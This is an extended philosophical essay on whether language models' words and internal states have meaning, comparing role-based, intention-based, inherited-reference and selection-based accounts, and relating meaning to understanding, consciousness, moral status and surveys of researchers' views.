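Piantadosi and Hill deny that meaning comes from reference, and their main example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass. It could have stamps bigger than a house for very large packages, or electronic tags that go inside the envelope. Intelligent ants might use pheromones. We would accept all of these as stamps, although most of us have never considered any of them. The argument is roughly this:

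1. We can tell that endlessly many strange things would be postage stamps.
2. We have never considered most of these things, so our concept can't consist of a set of referents that we have learned.
3. What lets us tell is the concept's role. A stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it.
4. So the role comes first, and it determines what the word refers to.

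The role also explains why the concept keeps up with changes elsewhere. Once people could pay by credit card, they knew they could buy stamps that way. Some words also seem to have a role but no referent. There is no king of San Francisco, but we can still work out that if there were one, he would live in the Presidio, a large park in the city.

If this is right, a language model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to get them delivered already has part of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach such roles because human concepts produced the text, much as we can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also cite a mathematical result about dynamical systems, that measurements of a single quantity over time are sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions. They draw a third comparison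 with AlphaFold, a network trained to predict the shapes of single proteins, which often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion although it has never encountered one.

The comparison with gravity looks less favourable than it did in 2022, since Vafa and colleagues' network predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law. But Piantadosi and Hill think that whether a model has learned the right roles is an empirical question. They insist that we can answer it only by examining how the model's internal states relate to one another, not from its design or training data. The experiments that replaced "Texas" with "California" provide the kind of evidence they asked for.

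The postage stamp is a convenient example for the argument because stamps have nothing in common except what people do with them. Tigers, by contrast, belong to the same species, so someone who has seen three can refer to all tigers, including those that look nothing like the three. The fourth step also requires more than the word's role. "Something you attach to a letter" picks out stamps only if "letter" already refers to letters. Our word "letter" does, but if none of a system's words were connected to the world, we could reassign what they all refer to without changing any of their roles.

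Piantadosi and Hill partly accept this. They treat reference as "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others, as colour does. They agree that Bender and Koller's octopus is missing some of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like. But people who didn't know that water is H₂O were also missing something, and "water" already had meaning before chemists found out.

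The concession makes their position more plausible but also brings it close to Harman's, in which a role includes relations to things outside the system. Block thought such a role was just an internal role with a theory of reference attached. The comparison with water is also less helpful than it seems. People in 1700 lacked some knowledge about water, but their word already referred to it, whereas the octopus's "coconut" may not refer to coconuts.

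### What goes on either side of "and"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, challenge the role account in its strongest case. They grant, for the sake of argument, that "and" gets its meaning from the rules for adding and removing it, and that language models follow those rules. But the rules are templates with blanks, and they describe conjunction only if whatever fills the blanks can be true or false. An AND gate follows the same pattern with high and low voltages, which are not true or false. So a model's "and" means *and* only if the strings on either side already express propositions.

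This goes further than swapping "true" and "false", which turns the gate for "and" into one for "or" but still treats the gate's two values as truth values. Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask why they should stand for truth values at all.

A role theorist can reply that the sentences don't need to have their meanings first. "And" and the sentences it joins could get their meanings together from the whole pattern of their use, like the physics terms that Block learned. Unlike lamps, a model's sentences are used to answer questions and draw conclusions. This reply will persuade only those who are already role theorists. But the objection also relies on a prior claim, that a model's outputs don't express propositions, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye support with a separate argument about what speakers intend.

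### Sita and the bat

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, even though her listeners would naturally interpret the sentence in a way that makes it true. If so, the meaning of "bat" depended on what Sita intended, not on the most sensible interpretation of her words.

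Hattiangadi and Schoubye find the same thing in sentences without ambiguous words. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130 cm five-year-old if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she means compared with people in general. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise from such cases to all language, arguing that marks and sounds have no meaning by themselves. Any set of them could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker must connect them to one in particular.

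The intention needn't be elaborate. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and she intends the animal if the animal concept is what leads her to say "bat". She doesn't have to think about conventions or be able to describe them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even this, for several reasons:

- Before a model processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are often just frequent strings of letters and not units of meaning.
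- The token for "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about mammals or cricket.
- The same kind of network can process images, proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors shows that they stand for language.
- Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one.
- A model picks each token partly at random, to a degree that engineers set, so it may give inconsistent answers to the same question.

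The second reason matters most, because having two concepts allowed Sita to intend one kind of bat, but it rests on a mistake about how these models work. The vector for "bat" is the same in every context only when the text enters the network. Each layer then recalculates it using the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different vectors in a sentence about a cave and a sentence about a cricket pitch. A model can therefore have two states where Hattiangadi and Schoubye find only one. The experiments on rhyming couplets also found something close to what they describe as a simple intention, a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. When researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a model's internal state, the word it later wrote often changed.

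The random choice of tokens does little to prove that a model's words lack meaning. Engineers can turn it off so that the model always picks the most probable token, and it would be strange if this gave the words a meaning they had lacked. The point about proteins and brain scans also seems to apply to brains, since the impulses in a nerve cell carry no label showing whether they began in the eye or the ear.

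A model's two states for "bat" might still be about two groups of texts rather than two kinds of thing, in which case the model can't intend to refer to an animal. But we would have to settle what the states are about before we could use the argument from intentions, so that argument can't show by itself that the outputs are meaningless.

### Words that bring their reference with them

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, a philosopher and a computational linguist, argued in 2024 that a model needn't have any such states, because its words already refer. In an example Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She has never heard of Peano, and she later repeats the claim to her maths teacher. Her claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. But it is still about Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician,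 even though she couldn't pick him out and her only belief about him is wrong. She refers to him because she got his name from people who use it for him.

Language models also get their words from people who use those words to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen describe the training data as "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", and hold that these histories are enough to give a model's words their reference. The philosopher Steffen Koch has also defended the view that language models can refer, by appealing to the history of the words they use.

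This responds directly to Bender and Koller, who argued that nobody can learn the relation between words and the world by observing only the words. Lucy didn't learn that relation either, but joined a practice in which it already held. The view also explains why some strings of letters don't refer. Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a drawing or a sentence. On this view, the trail isn't about anything because no speaker's use of a word had anything to do with its shape.

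The standard objection comes from Saul Kripke, who did the most to develop the idea that names pass from speaker to speaker in a chain. He pointed out that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. He concluded that whoever receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that reference requires at most a very slight intention, such as a general intention to take part in the linguistic community, and that they see no clear argument that models couldn't have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention wouldn't settle which sort of bat Sita meant. Jessica Pepp disagrees with Kripke and with Hattiangadi and Schoubye, arguing that reference doesn't require the speaker's intentions.

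Kripke's aardvark example shows that something must distinguish continuing an old use of a name from starting a new one, but not that this has to be an intention. Suppose a user tells a model that she has an aardvark called Napoleon, then asks what Napoleon eats and who lost the Battle of Waterloo. If the model answers "ants and termites" and then names the emperor, it has kept the two uses apart. Some difference in its internal states must have made this possible, and that difference plays the role Kripke gave to the intention.

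A more serious problem is that inheriting reference may be too easy. A program that picks words at random from old newspapers might print "Peano owns a submarine". Every word in that sentence has a long history of meaningful use. One could accept that "Peano" refers to Peano here, but deny that anyone has asserted anything about him. Or one could say that the program, unlike Lucy, doesn't really interact with a community. The second answer is more attractive, but it needs an account of what interaction involves, which will probably have to mention what the system does with the words it receives.

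Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, two other philosophers, propose a version that relies on causes alone, in which a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it, even if most of that information is false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a model has only one vector for the name. If a famous boxer is the main source of what the model has learned about "Muhammad", the name refers to the boxer even when the model is telling a customer with the same name his credit score. But the vector changes with the context, as it does for "bat", so Cappelen and Dever can reply that the main source of information in that conversation is the customer's own account. This reply requires the model to keep information about the customer separate from information about the boxer, so they also need facts about how the model uses the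 name.

### What training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that text connects a model to the world, but they think this is only half of what reference requires. They first circulated their argument in April 2023 and published the final version in February 2026. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

1. It stands in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing.
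2. It has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information.

A chain of writers and readers can satisfy the first condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what others have said and written, and a language model is one more link in that chain. Unlike people, models depend on such chains completely. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this makes a model's meanings derived. A state can come to refer to uranium with other people's help and still refer to it whether or not anyone interprets the state.

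Training has to satisfy the second condition, and the clearest case is training on human feedback. A model gives several answers to the same question, and people rank them. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and the model is then trained to produce answers that this network scores highly. If people rank true answers above false ones, training will strengthen the internal states that help produce true answers. Those states survive because they carry information about the world, just as the evolved robot's bit survived because it got earlier robots away from walls. A state that leads to a false answer has failed to do what training selected it for, so the account allows for misrepresentation. A model can even be wrong often, like an animal that runs from harmless noises because missing one predator would be fatal.

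A natural objection is that the people who rank the answers reward what they believe rather than what is true. If most of them think Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney". Even when they are right, they reward a true answer only because they believe it, much as the magnets in Dretske's bacteria indicated oxygen-free water only by indicating the direction of a magnetic field. The model's state could therefore mean either "Canberra is the capital" or "people will approve of 'Canberra'".

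Coelho Mollo and Millière think that worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided if we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That may be a fair response to the dispute over whether a frog's internal state means "frog food" or "small dark moving thing", which the frog's ordinary life gives us no reason to settle. It works less well for language models, because a model that tracks approval will behave differently from one that tracks the facts whenever the people giving feedback are mistaken. This objection is weaker for training in which a computer checks the answer, for example by running the model's code. But such training mainly teaches a model about code, and doesn't obviously help "Canberra" refer to Canberra.

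In a comment on their 2026 post, Wojciech Kryszak raises a different problem. Engineers tune ordinary industrial controllers until they work, so the controllers' internal states also persist because they guide successful behaviour. He asks what makes a language model different. On the basic account, perhaps nothing does. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate having content from having a mind, so they could accept that a controller's states have simple contents. They would still have to say whether it matters that an engineer adjusts a controller with a good idea of what each setting does, while nobody chooses a language model's individual states. The same difference made the evolved floor robot a better candidate for original meaning than the programmed one.

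### Prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière think, though more tentatively, that a model's states can in some cases refer before anyone gives it feedback. There are usually far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Suppose a collection of stories covers 100 situations and describes each in 1,000 ways. A network that memorised the stories would need 100,000 entries. If it tracked the situation and the manner of description separately, it would need only 1,100. Training a network of limited size to predict text therefore favours states that track the situation.

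Othello-GPT is their best example, because the rules of the game determine which moves are legal given the position of the discs. Ordinary text has few such rules, and they expect their argument to work only in limited areas. The philosopher Fintan Mallory begins from a weaker assumption, that training can lead a network to represent its data or more general features of the data. It is harder to show that the network represents the world, because a network that tracks which descriptions go together saves just as much space as one that tracks situations, if each situation has its own set of descriptions.

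### Why a camera or a body isn't enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can refer to things without sensory input or a body, since text and the right training can be enough. They also argue that adding both would not be sufficient, contrary to what many people expect. Their example is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Although CLIP receives photographs of dogs, they consider it a poor candidate for reference because its task was to match one kind of data with another. They consider a text-only model trained to give true answers a better candidate.

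They make the same point in an extreme form with an imaginary sensorigraph. A network trained on its recordings could produce endless streams of convincing experience, such as kicking a ball and hearing it hit the post, but it would still only be predicting what comes next, as a language model does.

SayCan, for example, uses a language model to control a robot. When asked for an apple, the model breaks the task into steps, such as finding the apple and picking it up, and a separate system moves the robot. If the robot drops the apple, nothing in the language model changes, so its states still refer to what they referred to before the model was connected to the robot.

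Newer robots run on models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, which learn from images, language, the robot's joint positions and its movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that training keeps some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that bring about the right result. This makes the models much closer to the floor robot that evolved by cleaning floors. They also avoid the problem about approval, because whether the robot has dropped an apple on the floor doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

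Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may have contents that match no human concept. Training gave these states their functions under pressures quite unlike those that shaped our concepts, so they may divide up the world differently. This would explain why English descriptions of the states are so often unsatisfactory. It also makes their conclusion less reassuring than it sounds, because a model's states could refer to things in the world without referring to what its words refer to in English.

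### Meaning on loan

In December 2025 Luciano Floridi and colleagues argued that language models bypass the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded. Floridi and Taddeo had earlier proposed that a machine grounds its own symbols only if nobody who already has meanings supplies them to it. A language model breaks this rule because the only meanings in its training text are other people's.

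Mandelkern and Linzen would accept most of these facts. They agree that the meaning comes from the people who wrote the text, but they think the model then has it too, so its "Peano" refers to Peano even if nobody ever reads the output. If the model's words have meaning only when people interpret them, an output that nobody reads is about nothing, like Dennett's dispenser with no owner to say which coins it is for.

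Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how we could learn from outputs that have no meaning of their own. If Sita finds a trail in the sand that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window", she can read it by pretending that an English speaker wrote it, even if she knows that an ant made it. They call this kind of meaning "ersatz" and think we read chatbots' outputs the same way. Suppose you ask whether any mammals can fly, and a model replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. You take "bat" to mean the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and false. You learn something true, although in their view there is no fact about which kind of bat the model meant.

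Pretence explains how we choose an interpretation, but not why the result is so often correct. Sita would be foolish to check her window because of what an ant had done. Believing the model about bats is sensible, because people who knew about bats wrote much of the text that shaped its answer. Calling both meanings ersatz hides this causal link between bats and the answer, which has no counterpart in the ant's case.

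Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier instead. A photocopy of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, means what the original means, although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this about the copier, because it preserves the meaning of what goes in, but they deny that a language model does the same. They imagine a language, English\*, that has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If its speakers had produced the same texts, a model trained on those texts would have ended up with the same parameters and would give the same outputs. They conclude that a model responds only to the statistics of the text, not to its meaning.

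But the photocopier fails this test too, since it would make the same marks from a book in English\* as from one in English. If it can preserve meaning just by preserving shapes, then failing to detect meaning can't disqualify a model. A better reason to doubt the comparison is that a model writes new sentences that have no original. Someone who believes in inherited reference will say that the words keep their meanings and grammar determines what they mean together, as when Lucy says something new about Peano. But the program that prints random words from newspapers could also produce a grammatical sentence, so they would need to add that a model, unlike that program, chooses its words in a way that depends on what people have used them to say.

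### Meaning as a standing in a practice

In an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a builder calls "slab" and an assistant brings a slab. Bringing a pillar would be a mistake, because the two have a settled way of using the word and the builder would send the pillar back. We can know what "slab" means without knowing what goes on in the assistant's head.

In the debate over language models, philosophers who follow Wittgenstein hold that to mean something by a word is to have a certain standing among people who use it. Having that standing involves others treating what you say as committing you to something, asking you for reasons and correcting you when you go wrong. On this view, inner representations are not the source of meaning. Researchers could find a perfect map of the world inside a model, or nothing recognisable, and neither finding would settle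 whether the model means anything by "slab". Gubelmann makes a similar claim, that English words need no grounding beyond the norms for using them.

The position easily explains error, which gave the referential accounts so much trouble. "Slab" has a standard of correctness because the builders enforce one. But a standing that other people confer looks like derived meaning. The dispenser that was moved to Panama also got a new standard of correctness from the people around it. One can answer that children depend on other people in the same way when they learn to speak. But children soon begin to correct others and to argue when others correct them, and a soft-drink dispenser can do neither. Language models fall somewhere between the two. They can dispute a correction and give a reason, though people don't usually hold them responsible for what they said last week.

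Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that a speaker's intention is still necessary to determine which practice she is following. In Britain "boot" can mean the storage space of a car, while in Canada it means footwear, so the meaning of "There is something in the boot" depends on which variety of English the speaker is using. But they also say that she can't use the sentence to mean the car's storage space among Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand. So the practice limits what she can intend. When the context allows only one practice, as in most conversations with a chatbot, it isn't clear what the intention adds.

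### Adding tools, cameras and memory

Many systems now combine a language model with web search, other software, cameras and memory that lasts across conversations. Suppose such a system controls a household's floor robot.

If Texas moves its capital to Houston, a model that can search the web will soon stop answering "Austin" when asked for the state's capital. For Mandelkern and Linzen, searching makes the model's answers more accurate but doesn't affect what they refer to, since "Austin" referred to Austin all along. Piantadosi and Hill would presumably say that it enriches the role of "capital", which now includes checking the web. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, searching gives the model fresh information about Texas, but this contributes to reference only if training favoured using that information because it led to correct answers. Someone who thinks the model's words derive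 their meaning from people's use of them can point out that people wrote the web pages too.

The camera is a bigger challenge to that last view. When the system reports that there is a dog on the sofa, it can't have borrowed the information from a text, because nobody has written about this dog. It may still have borrowed the category, because people labelled the pictures from which it learned what dogs look like. The camera also gives the system a way to settle which animal in the room "that dog" picks out, which it can't inherit from earlier speakers' use of "dog". Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider the suggestion that language models can use pronouns only to refer back to earlier words, because they can't survey their surroundings, but a system with a camera can.

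Memory raises the question of what has the content. Suppose the system writes itself a note that the spare charger is behind the blue chair, and reads it a week later when the robot's battery is low. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, to the temporary state of the whole system, to a part that does the planning, or to a loop of actions over time, and they leave the question open. The note is also a puzzle on their account, because it is new and no training selected it. But if training favoured writing notes that later proved useful, a new note could get its function from the mechanism that wrote it, as a new camouflage pattern does in Millikan's octopus example.

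For those who think meaning depends on having standing as a participant in a practice, memory may matter more than the camera, since a system that forgets each conversation can't keep a promise or learn from a correction. The note also nearly satisfies the success-based accounts, because it is useful if the charger is behind the blue chair. If somebody has moved the charger, the system will send the robot to the wrong place, whatever the people who wrote its training text were talking about.

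## What meaning has to do with understanding

Suppose that the household system's note really is about the charger, and that it became false when somebody moved the charger. We can still ask whether the system understands its own note, and whether it is conscious. That makes three separate claims:

- **Content:** some of the system's states are about something and can be right or wrong about it.
- **Understanding:** the system understands those states, or the words it reads and writes.
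- **Consciousness:** there is something it is like to be the system, as there is something it is like to taste coffee.

Some authors treat meaning as enough for understanding. For Bender and Koller, understanding an expression is recovering what a speaker uses it to convey, so a system that had learned the relation between the two would understand. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts views about whether language models have "semantic understanding" by the kind of meaning they attribute to the models and where they say that meaning comes from. Four two-way choices, none of them about consciousness, give sixteen possible positions. He found people arguing for five of these and prefers a sixth.

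Others deny that content is enough for understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a system can have states with content without understanding language, and Harnad thinks that even a perfectly grounded robot might mean nothing. The floor robot example gives some support to this view. If the robot evolved, its bit may well mean "obstacle ahead", but hardly anyone would say it understands what an obstacle is.

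### A cluster of abilities

Sloman would presumably explain this by how little the robot can do with its bit. He thought the ordinary word "understanding" covers a cluster of abilities, and that people, animals and machines can have different subsets of these abilities, with no clear boundary between those that understand and those that don't. His list includes comparing and changing one's own symbols, noticing that two descriptions conflict and finding out which is wrong, adding new symbols when the old ones are inadequate, and using symbols to form goals. The floor robot can do none of these things, but the household system can do several, since it can read its note, see from the camera that the charger is gone, and correct the note.

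Sloman also says that what people understand matters to them. For information to matter to a machine, he argues, the machine needs desires, likes and dislikes of its own. It would need parts that create goals, parts that compare them and, to be fully flexible, parts that can create new sources of goals. A machine without all this could understand well enough to be an "utterly slavish servant", but nobody should trust it to run a large company or look after children.

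Sloman argues that if a machine has formed its desires through years of experience, it is hard to maintain that they are only its programmer's. This argument has some force for language models, since nobody writes their tendencies line by line. But pursuing a goal doesn't prove that anything matters to the system. A floor robot that drives to its charger whenever its battery is low is pursuing a goal, but it is hard to believe that reaching the charger matters to it.

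On this view, the question "does it really understand?" often has no answer, but questions about each ability have answers. If someone thinks a machine with all the abilities would still lack something, Sloman challenges them to say precisely what it lacks.

### Whether meaning has to be felt

Harnad argues that meaning requires feeling. In 2003 he named grounding and consciousness as two properties that the symbols in a brain have and those in a computer lack. He wrote that a robot could live among us for a lifetime without anyone telling it apart from a person, and still have nobody inside "meaning meanings".

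Harnad (2011), in *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining*, gives the example of saying "I've lost a pound", where the speaker may mean money or weight. He holds that meaning one feels different from meaning the other, and that this difference is more than a difference in what the speaker does or is disposed to do. He also appeals to psychophysics, the measurement of how finely people can tell sensations apart. People judge whether two lights are equally bright by how the lights look to them. We tell meanings apart as constantly as we do sensations, so it would be surprising if the differences between meanings were unfelt.

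Judith Economos objected in a comment that idly wondering whether it will rain next Thursday feels like nothing, and no different from wondering about Wednesday. She said she just knows which day she wondered about. Harnad replied by asking how she could know this if she felt no difference. In asking this, he assumes she needs evidence about her own thoughts. Perhaps the thought about Thursday simply causes her to say "Thursday" when someone asks.

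If a man says "I've lost a pound" with the feeling that usually goes with losing weight, but searches his pockets for a coin and tells everyone he is looking for one, we would surely say he meant money. So the feeling doesn't seem to fix which meaning the words have. Harnad can accept this and say that grounding fixes what a state means, while feeling is needed for it to mean anything at all. His view then answers the status question, not the content question.

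The philosopher William Robinson told Harnad in a discussion on *Consciousness Online* that Searle's paper implies a different answer about what is missing in the Chinese Room. Searle does say he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but this is a claim about knowledge and reference, and he doesn't mention a feeling in making it.

Functionalists reply that understanding needn't be conscious. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Søgaard argued this in 2022, following Dennett's criticism of Searle, on the grounds that people can understand language unconsciously. Harnad would not call that understanding, since he thinks unconscious processes in our heads might as well be going on inside a toaster. The functionalists' evidence also comes from people who are conscious most of the time, so it may not apply to a system that never is.

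Harnad thinks a mechanism could detect an injury, pull the hand away and avoid fire in future without feeling anything, so feeling isn't needed to explain behaviour. This creates a serious problem for his position, because neither a machine's behaviour nor its reports about itself could then show that it means anything. In his blog post *Doing and Feeling*, Harnad points out that burglar alarms also monitor and report their internal states. When Harnad (2024) says in *Language Writ Large* that language models don't understand, he therefore relies on their lack of direct sensorimotor grounding, which is easier to check.

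### Moral status

Content alone gives a system no moral claim on us. If the floor robot's bit means "obstacle ahead", nobody wrongs the robot by making the bit false. A machine to which things matter, in Sloman's sense, is a better candidate for such a claim, because it has desires that we could frustrate. Someone who accepts Harnad's division between doing and feeling will naturally conclude that we can harm only what feels, however much it understands. But Harnad also thinks that only the machine could know for certain whether it feels.

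Sloman thought that even after we have described in detail how a machine resembles and differs from a human being, we are tempted to point inwardly at our own pain and ask whether the machine really has *this*. He compared this to pointing at a place in the air and asking whether your finger will be in *this* location in five minutes. Since Einstein, we know that question has no answer until we say what the location is relative to. Sloman concluded that the question about the machine is ultimately ethical, "not just a factual one", and calls for a practical decision about how to treat such machines.

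The comparison won't persuade Harnad, who thinks that whether something hurts is a plain fact, not a matter of how we choose to describe a network of relationships. But Sloman is right that the facts wouldn't settle what to do. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. Both groups were largely divided on whether we should protect the welfare of AI systems for their own sake, even if they had subjective experience. The median researcher would need to be 65% confident that a system had such experience before giving it some moral consideration, though some ethicists think a realistic possibility is enough.

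### What performance shows

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the language model made by his employer, Anthropic, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

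Mathematics is the best case for a functional account, because a mathematical symbol's role may be all there is to its meaning. Prime numbers don't cause thoughts the way a wall presses a robot's bumper, and Sloman's definition of reference to numbers requires only that a system manipulate symbols correctly. The standard of success is also internal, since a proof is correct if each step follows from what came before. If meaning *prime* is just a matter of using "prime" correctly, a system that can find such a proof has passed one of the hardest tests of whether it means *prime*.

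Harnad disagrees even here, because he holds that the numerals in a running desk calculator are as meaningless as numerals on a page until someone reads them. The Lean proof checker seems to support his view, since it goes through all 17 million lines and few people would say that it understands primes. But a checker needs only the rules for single steps, while a system that finds a proof has to choose, from an enormous number of permitted steps, the few that lead to one. Sloman would count this as a real difference in understanding, but Harnad regards both checking and finding proofs as only doing.

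Success with primes doesn't settle whether the same model's word "charger" refers to chargers. The proof would be just as correct in a universe without chargers. A mathematician in a windowless room can keep discovering facts about primes, but can't find out whether the charger is still behind the blue chair. Sloman himself argued that a thinker also needs some causal link to the world to refer to physical things, and proving theorems about primes can't provide that link.

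Models do less well at ordinary research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

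The models may be unable to tell which findings matter because they get too little feedback on this. A computer can check a proof, so a model can get endless feedback on its attempts, but nobody has a program that checks whether a report leads with the right finding. Another possible explanation, which fits Sloman's point, is that nothing matters to the models. These failures are no evidence that the models' states lack content, since a careless employee who misses the main result of a study still has thoughts about the study.

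Success in tests is also hard to interpret. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding a subject as the ability to answer questions across its whole scope. Nobody can ask every question, so the paper proposes asking a random sample and accepting high confidence instead of certainty. For example, a system that gets more than 1% of questions wrong has less than a 5% chance of answering all 300 randomly chosen questions correctly. Explanations help further because each one in effect answers many similar questions.

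Such a sample supports conclusions only about the range of questions it came from. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) studied how well models, most of them now old, identify expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Robert" and a later "he". The models did well on standard tests but often failed when Porada changed the conditions slightly, in ways that we wouldn't expect to trouble a person.

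### What researchers believe

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), the best-known survey on the question, asked language-processing researchers whether "some generative model trained only on text" could, given enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Among those who took a side, 51% agreed. The figure rose to 67% for a model that also had access to images or data from sensors and motors. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could in principle measure how well a model understands.

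The even split partly depends on who answered. The results cover 327 people, about 5% of the researchers the survey targeted. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe, and Americans were heavily overrepresented. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined and told people to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Two researchers with the same beliefs about what models can do could therefore have given opposite answers.

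*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 about which features of intelligence current systems lack. Only 36% ticked language understanding, while 63% ticked consciousness. At least 27% must have ticked consciousness but not understanding, which suggests that many researchers separate the two. But a blank box is weak evidence of what someone believes, since 47% left embodiment blank even though a chatbot has no body. Højer and colleagues interpret their result as a shift since 2022, although the earlier question was about what some possible model could do.

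In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median AI researcher put the chance that any AI system already had subjective experience at 1%, and the chance that one would by 2100 at 70%. Most of the public thought an AI would need such experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. The survey listed no ability that most of the researchers thought required such experience.

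*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly how much depends on definitions. Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether language models know things. Only 11% of the philosophers said yes, compared with 34% of the computer scientists, and the two groups also preferred different definitions of knowledge. The researchers then questioned the language model Llama 3, which answered, as many people probably would, that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals don't. Llama 3 didn't know that platypuses are mammals under a definition that requires consistent beliefs, but it did under one that requires a true belief with a good justification, because it could explain correctly why they count as mammals.

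Writers can use these surveys to learn which premises researchers in the field won't accept without argument. The surveys are much poorer evidence about whether a model's states have content, because knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone an expert on theories of meaning. They are also dated. The latest closed almost two years before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A more useful survey would avoid the word "understand" and use specific cases instead. For example, respondents could judge whether a model's answer "Austin" would become false if Texas moved its capital, and whether it would still become false if nobody ever read it.
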